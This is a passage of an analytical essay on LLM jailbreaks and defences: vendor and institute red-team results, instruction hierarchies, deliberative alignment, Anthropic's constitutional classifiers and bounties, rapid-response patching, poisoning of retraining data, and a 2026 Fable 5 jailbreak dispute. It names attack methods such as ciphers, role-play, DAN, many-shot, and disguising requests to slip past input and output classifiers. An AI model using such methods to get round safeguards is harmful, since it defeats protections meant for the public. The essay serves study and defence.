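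SPLX's scenarios also covered security, trustworthiness and "business alignment", so the totals are not jailbreak rates. SC Media reports that GPT-5 passed only 1.7% of the business alignment tests without a system prompt, which is unsurprising if the model had no business instructions to follow. It passed 13.6% of the safety tests without a system prompt and 57.1% with a basic one. These results are still poor, but they come from one vendor's own tests.

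Other evidence is more favourable to GPT-5. OpenAI's published results on StrongREJECT, an academic jailbreak test, were comparable for GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4o, which is evidence of neither progress against jailbreaks nor a large decline. GPT-5 was also among the American models in CAISI's evaluation, which together answered only 8% of malicious requests made with a common jailbreak. The vendors showed that a skilled person could still get through on the first day, but CAISI's figure suggests that most people who pasted in a public prompt would fail.

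OpenAI told SC Media that it was continually improving its safeguards and that internal and external testers had spent about 5,000 hours attacking the model before release. It did not say whether it had fixed the three reported jailbreaks.

### Whether protection lasts from one model to the next

Over a longer period, *JailMeter* reported that old jailbreak methods worked less well on newer models. The decline was clearest within a single model family. The test used 60 malicious questions and counted a jailbreak as successful only if the model gave a complete answer to the original question. It seems to have used the same prepared set of prompts on all the models, so its results describe old prompts better than they describe attackers who adapt.

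Several methods did much worse under the strict standard in *JailMeter* than in the papers that introduced them. Their repeated rewriting had changed the question, so the model complied but no longer answered the original request. Part of such a method's apparent decline may therefore come from better scoring rather than a patch. Smaller models sometimes resisted better than larger ones because they couldn't follow a complicated jailbreak, and a more capable successor might lose that protection.

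In a later test of 15 models, the security vendor Cisco still found very large differences between companies. Single-message attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 2.74% on GPT-5.4 and 64.91% on the weakest model. Attacks spread over longer conversations succeeded 11.16% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 24.68% on GPT-5.4. Turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of these longer attacks by almost 45 percentage points. Users who see only the product's name may not know whether reasoning is on.

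An update can also weaken protection within one company's line of models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* found that a single persuasive message succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Fable 5 but in 7.63% on Fable 5.1. The success rate of TAP, a much slower method, rose less sharply, from 5.02% to 8.75%, so the single message became almost as effective as TAP. Fable 5's results would therefore have badly understated its successor's vulnerability to persuasion. The study measured only outcomes, so the cause could be a change in training, in the filters or in something unrelated to safety.

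Old attacks can also return in a less recognisable form. *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that ideas from jailbreaks that had stopped working became useful again as parts of new attack procedures.

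## Defences meant to cover unseen jailbreaks, 2024 to 2026

Because old ideas keep returning in new prompts, companies have also tried to defend against jailbreaks that nobody has written yet. In April 2024 OpenAI published a method for training models to rank instructions by who gave them, and in December it described models that reason about its written rules before answering. Anthropic followed in early 2025 with classifiers that check both the prompt and the answer. The evidence for the classifiers is by far the strongest, because Anthropic paid people to attack them and published the results.

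### Ranking instructions by their source

A chatbot's input mixes the system prompt, the user's messages and sometimes web search results written by strangers. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models were easy to attack because they gave all this text much the same authority. They compared this to a computer on which every program runs with full administrator rights.

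They propose ranking instructions in a fixed order, with the system prompt first, the user second and search results or other tool output last. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones. If it conflicts with them, the model should ignore it, or refuse if it can't continue otherwise. For example, the bookseller's chatbot should switch to Spanish when a user asks, but should ignore a user's claim that the bookseller now allows it to reveal endings.

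Wallace and colleagues used other models to generate the training examples. For compatible instructions, a model split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into separate instructions and placed them at different ranks. The model being trained learned to give the answer that the whole request would have produced. When instructions conflicted, it usually learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a copy fine-tuned without them.

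Jailbreaks don't obviously fit this scheme, because they often conflict with a model's safety training rather than with an earlier instruction. Wallace and colleagues left them out of the training data to see whether the protection would still extend to them. They tested the model on forbidden requests placed in wrappers from JailbreakChat and in others that had worked on ChatGPT, and used GPT-4 to judge whether it refused. Robustness to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%. At face value, this is protection at the fourth level of change, since the training examples showed other kinds of attack.

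The exclusion was incomplete, though. One training example teaches the model to refuse when a user tells it that it is now DAN, and JailbreakChat contained many prompts related to DAN.

The test put the jailbreaks in the system prompt, which has the highest rank, so a model that had only learned to rank instructions would be expected to obey them. The gain must therefore come from something else, perhaps a general tendency to resist text that tries to override rules. The trained model also refused harmless requests more often when they came inside JailbreakChat wrappers, which fits this explanation. The GPT-3.5 snapshot of November 2023 had done the same. Wallace and colleagues did not expect a noticeable loss in ordinary use, but they thought their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

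OpenAI went on to use the hierarchy in o1. The o1 system card, published in December (OpenAI, 2024), describes three ranks, for system, developer and user messages. One of its tests closely resembles the bookseller's problem. The model plays a mathematics tutor who must not give away a solution, and the user tries to trick it. When the rule was in the system message, GPT-4o withheld the solution in 33% of cases and o1 in 95%.

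Results were less impressive on plainer conflicts. When a user's message contradicted the system message, o1 correctly followed the system message 78% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4o. o1 did worse than GPT-4o (70% against 82%) on a test where a developer's message was written to make the model say a banned phrase. The two models differ in much more than this training, so the comparison can't show how much the hierarchy contributed.

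The basic weakness persisted after the first fix. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), models' failure to separate instructions from data, or to rank conflicting instructions, has been documented "across nearly every deployment surface". The paper's method trains models to follow a hierarchy with five ranks and penalises more serious violations more heavily.

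### Reasoning about written rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives two reasons for jailbreaks and needless refusals. A model has to respond at once, with no time to think about a difficult case. It also never sees the company's rules, only a large number of examples from which it has to infer them. OpenAI changed both in the o-series:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
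2. It gives a model safety-related prompts together with the relevant rules, and collects responses whose reasoning refers to those rules.
3. It removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what is left, so that the model learns to recall the rules unaided.
4. In reinforcement learning, a reward model that can see the rules scores the new model's responses.

No person has to write or label the answers, so OpenAI can produce this training data in large amounts.

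Such training should transfer to new jailbreaks because a rule against helping criminals applies however a request is worded or encoded, provided that the model identifies what the user wants. In OpenAI's main example, a user writes a request in a simple letter-substitution cipher. The model decodes it, identifies the attempted trick in its reasoning, reviews the policy and refuses. The same process could stop the Base64-encoded requests that had got past GPT-4's refusals.

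OpenAI reported "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios", meaning situations unlike those in training. Its main comparison used StrongREJECT, a benchmark that draws on common attacks in the literature, and o1 scored higher than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The metric, goodness@0.1, counts only the most successful 10% of jailbreak techniques for each request. If a model resists 27 of 30 techniques, its average is 90%, but its goodness@0.1 is zero because only the three successful techniques count.

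On OpenAI's harder set of harmful requests, o1 gave safe responses 92% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. It also complied slightly more often than GPT-4o (94% against 92%) on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. By contrast, most retraining patches, including the one for past-tense requests, had made models refuse more harmless questions.

These results are still mostly for old jailbreaks. According to the system card, the four jailbreak tests measured "robustness to known jailbreaks", which OpenAI took from ChatGPT traffic, public prompts, its own testers and StrongREJECT. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that people had designed these jailbreaks for models that did not reason about rules, and he expected new ones to target the reasoning itself. He also thought a model could recognise most jailbreaks in circulation just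 by considering whether a prompt looked like one, which is a fair reason to think the gain against copied prompts was real.

Outside tests support both points. Past-tense requests had worked almost as often on o1-preview as on GPT-4o. *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024) found that o1 sometimes failed to reason about safety, especially when the prompt used mathematical encoding, and that its reasoning sometimes became confused and bypassed the safeguards. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in such models to the base model and tries to correct it while the model is answering.

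### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic added separate safeguards around Claude. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to screen prompts and another to screen answers. They narrowed the problem to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To make such a weapon, someone without expertise would need detailed and reliable answers to a long series of questions, so a jailbreak that works once is of limited use. Sharma and colleagues therefore set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which they define as jailbreaks that work on the vast majority of requests in one subject.

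The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary language, of the kinds of content that the classifiers should allow and block. In the version for chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is allowed and obtaining restricted chemicals is not. Anthropic turned the list into training data in four steps:

1. A model without refusal training writes requests for each item on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers.
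2. Programs and other models vary this text by translating it, paraphrasing it and putting it into known jailbreaks, sometimes in combination.
3. A model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks, including long prompts and conversations over several messages.
4. Anthropic adds a large pool of harmless text, so that the classifiers also learn what to let through.

The company covers a new danger by editing the list and generating new data. For example, a bookseller who noticed users asking about motives could add motives to the list without waiting for examples from real users.

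The input classifier looks for harmful requests. It also looks for attempts to agree on a code with the model, because a coded answer could get past the output classifier. After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the classifier cuts the answer off, which might happen mid-sentence.

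Sharma and colleagues trained the output classifier to minimise this loss:

*L* = *λ* × *L*text + Σ *B*(*y*, *p*ₜ)

Here *y* is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and *p*ₜ is the classifier's estimate after *t* tokens. *B* is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from *y*, summed over all the tokens. *L*text, weighted by *λ*, is the usual loss for predicting text and helps prevent overfitting. Early in training, *p*ₜ is the latest estimate. It gradually becomes the highest estimate so far, because in real use a single estimate above the threshold ends the answer.

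When Shen and colleagues applied OpenAI's moderation tool to answers in 2023, it caught little, so researchers needed to test whether classifiers trained this way would do better.

### Two months' worth of attackers

Anthropic tested a first version through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 of them actively took part. They included academics, professional testers and newcomers. Anthropic gave them ten forbidden questions, told them how the system worked and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten. It paid $95,000 in total, mostly for partial successes.

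Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants spent about 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. Anthropic's publicity used the lower end of that interval, "over 3,000 hours". The researchers calibrated the estimate with participants' own reports, which may be too high.

An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as the answers of a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports contained qualifying answers to all ten questions, though nine contained more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report contained more than five qualifying answers, and the most successful participant had six across all of their reports.

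Participants who submitted the better reports mostly exploited the scoring. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others obtained very long answers that scored points because of their length. No successful attempt used many-shot prompts or well-known universal jailbreaks, although participants knew about such techniques and tried several of them.

One report seemed at first to contain answers to every question. Anthropic traced this to a software bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count it as a failure of the classifiers, though an attacker would still have received the extra text.

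They also took a random tenth of the participants' prompts and ran it on four versions of the system:

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without refusal training | about 16% |
| Model with refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The rate is low even without refusal training, probably because participants had changed the questions so much that the answers were no longer very harmful. Refusal training alone made almost no difference on these prompts, and the input classifier accounted for most of the reduction.

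Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had asked only for a universal jailbreak, because he thought a jailbreak that answered some of the questions would still have exposed a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues reply, in effect, that an attacker is unlikely to get every step of a long process. For example, if an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, independently of the others, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because an attacker who fails can try again or look up the missing step elsewhere. Willison's objection still holds for subjects where a single answer is enough to do the damage.

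The more serious problem with the first version was that it was unusable, because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. A system can block many jailbreaks simply by refusing that much, so the bounty alone is weak evidence of how well a usable product would resist them.

### A usable version and its public test

Sharma and colleagues then built a second version that covered only chemical weapons. They described far more harmless content in the constitution, chose new thresholds and used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for both classifiers. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. The increase was larger for harmless chemistry questions. Running the classifiers required 23.7% more computation.

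In automated tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers. The tests included 5,681 attempts using techniques that Anthropic had left out when it varied the training data. Some of these techniques were entirely new, and others targeted systems with classifiers. This is much better evidence of protection at the fourth level than OpenAI had offered. The variation in the training data plausibly explains the protection, since the classifiers generally improved as the researchers added more kinds of it.

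Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset, and the held-out attacks came from the same dataset, so the figure may slightly overstate how well the classifier works. A fixed list of attacks is also easier to stop than a person who sees what the classifier blocks and tries something else.

In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded model online and invited anyone to attack it until 10 February. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*, the challenge was to beat eight levels, all about chemical weapons, with one jailbreak. The Decoder reported that somebody got through all eight within six days, after participants had spent about 3,700 hours and sent 300,000 messages. At that point, nobody had found a single jailbreak that worked on every level.

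Four participants soon passed all eight levels, one of them with what Anthropic accepted as a true universal jailbreak. An unofficial summary of the research, also called *Constitutional Classifiers*, lists 339 active participants. The successful techniques included ciphers and role-play, both of which Wei and colleagues had tested in 2023. Anthropic had trained the classifiers on many examples of each, but a determined person could still find a form that the training had missed.

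About 1% of the participants got past the system, and it took them days, whereas DAN had spread because anyone could paste it. The system still failed within a week of opening to the public, after surviving a bounty programme in which participants spent a similar number of hours. Part of the reason is probably that the public tested a more usable version, which blocked far fewer harmless requests than the prototype used in the bounty programme.

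### What Anthropic changed

According to its research page *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic wanted the classifiers because its safety policy allowed it to release models with dangerous knowledge of weapons only if it could reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A working jailbreak would undo that reduction. In May 2025, the company released Claude Opus 4 with Constitutional Classifiers among its protections.

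Anthropic's researchers kept attacking the design, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports two weaknesses. Some attackers disguised a request so that the input classifier, which checked only the prompt, did not flag it. Others got the model to phrase its answer so that it looked harmless to the output classifier, which checked only the answer.

These disguises can make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, but scored 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. A person who gets past the classifiers this way may receive poor advice and be unable to tell. Cunningham and colleagues were not much reassured, because the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

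Their main fix is an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. It takes about 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers, so they added one that uses less compute to check every conversation first and pass suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. This first classifier can be oversensitive because a flagged conversation gets a second check instead of a refusal. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement, with a fast first filter that looks for dangerous topics.

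The final version replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe, which reads the activations that the chatbot's model computes anyway while writing an answer. In its simplest form, the probe's estimate is

*p* = *σ*(*w* · *a* + *b*)

where *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and *σ* converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. This is very little work. By Cunningham and colleagues' calculation for one open model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

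A single odd token can trigger a probe, so the researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens during training. They also weighted the training towards the parts of the text that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. Without this weighting, the probe would have learned to flag harmless openings that precede harmful answers.

The probe and the separate classifier tend to miss different attacks, so combining them works better than combining two separate classifiers. For suspicious conversations, the final score gives the probe 55% of the weight and the classifier 45%.

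People attacked every version under bounty rules like those of 2024. The table counts "high-risk" jailbreaks, which got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Computing cost, earlier pair = 100 | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
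| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two separate classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final version needs less computation. Cunningham and colleagues ran it on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the probe sent only about 5.5% of that traffic to the more computationally intensive classifier.

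Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper, but their own rebuilt version of the earlier pair of classifiers had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. Most of the reduction therefore came before the new design, or from a different way of measuring.

The final system was probably more robust than the earlier pair. It had about a quarter as many high-risk jailbreaks per attempt, but this is based on a single jailbreak. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed against both systems, chance alone would have produced a gap this large about 15% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments along the way.

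The time needed to find jailbreaks supports the same conclusion, with the same uncertainty. Participants took an average of 27 hours to find each of four universal jailbreaks against the earlier pair of classifiers, and 100 hours to find the only one against the exchange classifier. Nobody found a universal jailbreak against the final system in about 1,736 hours, though its one high-risk jailbreak took only 30 hours to find.

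A bounty programme also draws only on the people who join it. Participants found no universal jailbreak for the two classifiers in sequence, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacks many companies' models with much the same team, which makes its results easier to compare. According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, it had evaluated more than 30 models since November 2023. One of its measures is how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak.

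That time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Davies, one of the institute's researchers, gives the figures as 10 minutes and 7 hours in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), for models released about six months apart. The institute also broke every system it tested.

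The gain was confined to certain subjects. Davies reported that getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. He attributed the difference to companies deliberately investing in defending against a few kinds of request. A model can therefore look very robust in its maker's own report even if users post offensive output from it soon after release. Providers also differed widely. Breaking one company's latest model might take 30 minutes and another's 5 hours.

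More capable models were not necessarily more resistant to jailbreaks. Across the models tested, scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (*R*² = 0.097). This result tempers OpenAI's hope that progress in reasoning would also bring progress in safety. Reasoning may give companies a new way to train refusals, but they still have to do that training.

The hours needed to find a jailbreak are a better measure than a yes-or-no verdict, but they depend on who is attacking. The institute's experts presumably improve with practice, in which case the 40-fold figure understates the progress. Their methods could also suit one company's safeguards better than another's. Seven hours is one working day for a skilled attacker, which offers little protection against a well-funded group.

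In the guarded subjects, copied prompts now mostly fail, and experts need hours or days where they once needed minutes. The classifiers achieved this against techniques missing from their training data, which no patch from 2023 had clearly done. However, the February demonstration, the outside experts' results and the institute's unbroken record are evidence that the defences still fail. The progress seems to me more important for casual misuse, and the failures for determined attackers.

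Even if an expert needs a day to find a universal jailbreak, anyone else can copy it in a minute. Its value to attackers therefore depends on how soon the company learns of it and responds, as Anthropic did with a new classifier for Fable 5 in June 2026.

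## Rapid patching as a routine, and the Fable 5 fix of June 2026

Some researchers have proposed making a quick response the main defence against jailbreaks. A company would accept that some jailbreaks will work, watch for them and retrain its safeguards soon after each one appears. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) argued for this in *Rapid Response*, partly because attempts at lasting fixes had a poor record. Attackers had publicly broken even strong defences such as circuit breakers within hours of release, and a decade of similar research on image recognition had made little progress.

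### Retraining on a few examples

The method starts after a jailbreak has already succeeded:

1. The company finds the jailbreak, for instance by reviewing answers after users have received them.
2. A language model summarises the trick and writes many new prompts that apply it to other forbidden requests. Peng and colleagues call this "proliferation".
3. The company retrains an input classifier on these prompts, mixed with an equal number of harmless ones.
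4. It adjusts the classifier's threshold so that the system refuses about as often as before.

Peng and colleagues tested this with Llama Guard 2, an open classifier from Meta, in front of GPT-4o and two small open models. They used six known attack methods and generated up to 1,000 new prompts for each. After the classifier had learned from one successful example of each method, the average success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks of the same kinds and more than 15 for altered attacks. An attack that had worked half the time would then work about 0.2% of the time in its original form and about 3% when altered.

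How much the second figure says about patch transfer depends on how different the altered attacks were.

| Method | What the classifier learned from | Altered version in the test |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Prompts that a model revises until they work | The same, with some words translated or misspelled and random characters added |
| ReNeLLM | A request hidden in a table or a program to complete | A request hidden in a paragraph to complete |
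| Skeleton Key | A demand to add a warning instead of refusing | The same, plus a demand to begin by agreeing |
| Many-shot | A series of invented harmful answers | A longer series |
| Crescendo | A conversation that escalates gradually | The same, with the user's messages encoded |
| Cipher | Requests in a letter-shift cipher or number codes | Requests in Morse code |

The misspelled PAIR prompts and the longer many-shot prompts are little more than paraphrases, while Morse code and the paragraph format present a familiar technique in a new form. Encoded Crescendo conversations change the most because they combine two techniques, but the classifier was trained on examples of both. The test therefore goes no further than the third level of change. It never leaves one method out of the training data to see whether the classifier would still recognise it.

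Most of the reduction in successful attacks came from the generated variants. When Peng and colleagues retrained the classifier only on the jailbreaks they had observed, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time, averaged over original and altered versions. With the full set of generated prompts, the rate fell to about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the prompts helped less. The researchers also had a model write text-matching rules, similar to the one Kolter suspected companies of using against his suffix. These rules worked well against the original attacks after one example but lost far more of their effect when the attacks changed.

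The side effects looked small partly because of how the researchers measured them. They took their harmless prompts from a version of WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, that had been filtered for inappropriate content. Such a filter probably removes many of the borderline questions that a stricter classifier would wrongly block. The attacks came from fixed test sets, so nobody searched the retrained classifier for gaps. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the system responds may be able to design around it.

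They also explain that this approach is suitable only if the company can notice the jailbreak and respond before somebody does serious damage with it. That is plausible if the damage takes weeks of questions and answers, but not if one answer is enough. Piet and colleagues' weekly retraining similarly relied on having time to respond.

### Counting on a patch every day

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) made this kind of patching part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their example is a hypothetical company whose chatbot could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The company collects jailbreaks from its output classifiers, the internet and a bounty programme, and buys them on black markets if they become cheap enough for a novice. It adds them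 to its training data and updates the chatbot and the classifiers every 24 hours.

The argument treats safeguards as a cost in time:

*p*after(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*before(*r*/*Q*)

Here *p* is the attacker's chance of success after a given amount of time, with safeguards ("after") or without them ("before"). The attacker gets *r* requests answered and can use *Q* answers a day, and *E*(*r*) is the extra time spent getting past the safeguards. The attacker makes the same progress as without safeguards, but later, and some attackers will give up first.

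Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and can use three a day. Without patches, one universal jailbreak is enough. If the company patches every jailbreak within a day, the attacker needs about 20 of them. At seven hours each, that is 140 hours of work instead of seven. But if ten minutes of rewording gets the old jailbreak working again each day, the total is only about ten hours. So even reliable daily patching slows the attacker much less when the patches don't transfer to reworded jailbreaks.

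Clymer and colleagues suggest that when an attacker working for the company finds a jailbreak, the company should make several edited versions of it and give each to a different tester. Their aim is to get a less noisy estimate from a small number of jailbreaks, but the results could also show how easily people revive a jailbreak after a patch.

The plan's second, slower deadline gives the company one month to improve its safeguards or restrict access if the estimated risk approaches the company's limit. In an example simulation, risk passed the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, which left enough time to respond. The one-month period is arbitrary, and the three-month result depends on uncertain inputs. Clymer and colleagues leave open how to handle threats that need only a few requests or develop within days.

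### Corrupting the training data

A company that retrains on jailbreaks from the public lets attackers write part of its training data. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed that a few dozen crafted submissions, or fewer, can do a lot of harm. They write that Anthropic adopted Rapid Response for the safeguards it introduced in May 2025 and that OpenAI has proposed something similar.

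The retraining set in the experiment contained 6,000 prompts, half generated jailbreaks and half harmless. Corrupting 1% of it took only 18 crafted jailbreaks, because the model that writes variants produced multiple variants of each one. The crafted prompts still worked as jailbreaks, so a company that checked them would have had reason to keep them.

Huang and colleagues used this to make the classifier block harmless prompts on a chosen subject. After the corrupted retraining, it flagged 98% of questions about professional law, while uncorrupted versions flagged almost none. An attacker could make a chatbot useless for one profession this way, or force the company to loosen its classifier for everybody. Separately, they made the classifier miss harmful prompts that mentioned a chosen harmless topic. It missed up to 96% of plainly harmful requests, and the weakness extended to attack methods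 that the same round of retraining was supposed to stop.

Clymer and colleagues had set data poisoning aside because they thought nobody capable of it would want to help a novice build a pathogen. The attacker Huang and colleagues describe weakens that reasoning, since he or she needs no access to the company and does not have to share the novice's aims. Somebody who corrupted the classifier to annoy a competitor would still have damaged the safeguard.

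The experiment demonstrated the threat but left its size uncertain. It used Llama Guard 4 as the main classifier and Google's Gemini models to write the variants, not Anthropic's own system. Eighteen bad jailbreaks would also have less effect at a company that receives thousands from many people. Some defences worked. A language model that screened submissions missed about 10% of the corrupted ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. Replacing Gemini with Meta-SecAlign-70B, the model trained to ignore hidden instructions, cut the false positives on law from 98% to zero. But Huang and colleagues had used fixed prompts, and the AI-designed suffixes in *Claudini* later defeated the same Meta model. A person could review each submission instead, but this would sacrifice some of the speed that makes the method useful.

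### From release to suspension in three days

The best-documented quick patch of 2026 happened under pressure from the US government. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Anthropic considers that model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. It gave Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work, and made Fable 5 available to everyone else with classifiers meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests.

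According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could investigate jailbreaks. Retraining a model after a jailbreak is hard without such records, but keeping them takes away some of customers' privacy.

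Claims of jailbreaks soon followed. Pliny the Liberator, a hacker who had earlier claimed to have extracted GPT-4o's system prompt, posted screenshots of what he presented as useful answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier on Security, 2026), however, described the model's restriction on cyberattacks as jailbroken.

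A report from Amazon had much larger consequences. Amazon's researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and hosts its models. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported that Amazon CEO Andy Jassy personally alerted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

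At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order that barred foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. It could not reliably check nationality right away, so it cut off everybody. Willison's script recorded that Fable 5 stopped responding to him at 9:59 p.m. Withdrawing the model took less than five hours and was the fastest response of the episode. It blocked the reported technique and every variant, along with all legitimate use.

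### The dispute over severity

Anthropic argued that the government had overreacted. It said that evening that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to the company, the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It added that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially halt across the industry.

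Anthropic later supported this with tests showing that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. These results are good evidence that Amazon's examples gave an attacker little that was new, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have extracted, because a researcher can demonstrate a bypass without picking a difficult target.

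Anthropic also explained that its classifiers had been blocking such ordinary work because it sets them to block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release. The bookseller could do the same by having the chatbot refuse every question about the last three chapters. A reader who tricks it into describing the weather in one of them gets past the safeguard without learning the murderer's name. Anthropic considered all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June to be of this minor kind. The margin is a sensible way to limit the damage from jailbreaks that nobody has seen yet, but Anthropic decides where it ends and had an obvious interest in placing Amazon's finding inside it.

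The government's case is harder to assess because most of it reached the public second-hand. Anthropic said the order gave no details of the security concern. AInauten's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks*, a short summary of reporting by WIRED, describes a much more serious concern than one coding prompt. The National Security Agency had reportedly concluded that users could disable Fable 5's safeguards and reach the restricted abilities of Mythos in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. Officials reportedly would not allow a new release until it had safeguards that no jailbreak could bypass. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Just Got Killed by Export Controls*, an article for software developers, adds that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had "refused" to fix the problem before the order.

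If the NSA's reported conclusion was right, a patch for Amazon's technique could not have been enough. According to Anthropic, however, researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both assessments could be true, since the UK institute has found that experts can need hours to break safeguards and still succeed every time. The government lifted the controls while Anthropic was still saying that full resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible.

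### The new classifier and the return

The two sides reached an agreement in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again and wrote that the talks had brought "significant progress", according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, which discloses that one of its writers sits on Amazon's board. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

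In between, Anthropic trained a classifier to target the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It gave no figure for variants, so the 99% is evidence of a good patch only at the first level of change, and perhaps the second if the tests included rewordings.

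Variants could succeed at a very different rate, so the figure for the original technique is a poor guide to them. After the patch in Peng and colleagues' benchmark, altered attacks kept about 16 times as large a share of the original attack's success rate as unaltered ones did. The ratio may not hold for Fable 5, whose safeguards are much stronger than Llama Guard 2, but if it did, a technique that now works 1% of the time could have variants that work 16% of the time.

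A broad patch would also have been unusually hard to make without hurting ordinary users. DAN had a recognisable character and an adversarial suffix looks like gibberish, but a request to read and repair code looks like ordinary programming. A classifier that catches many versions of that request will also block a lot of legitimate work. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found the same problem with past-tense phrasing, which historians also use.

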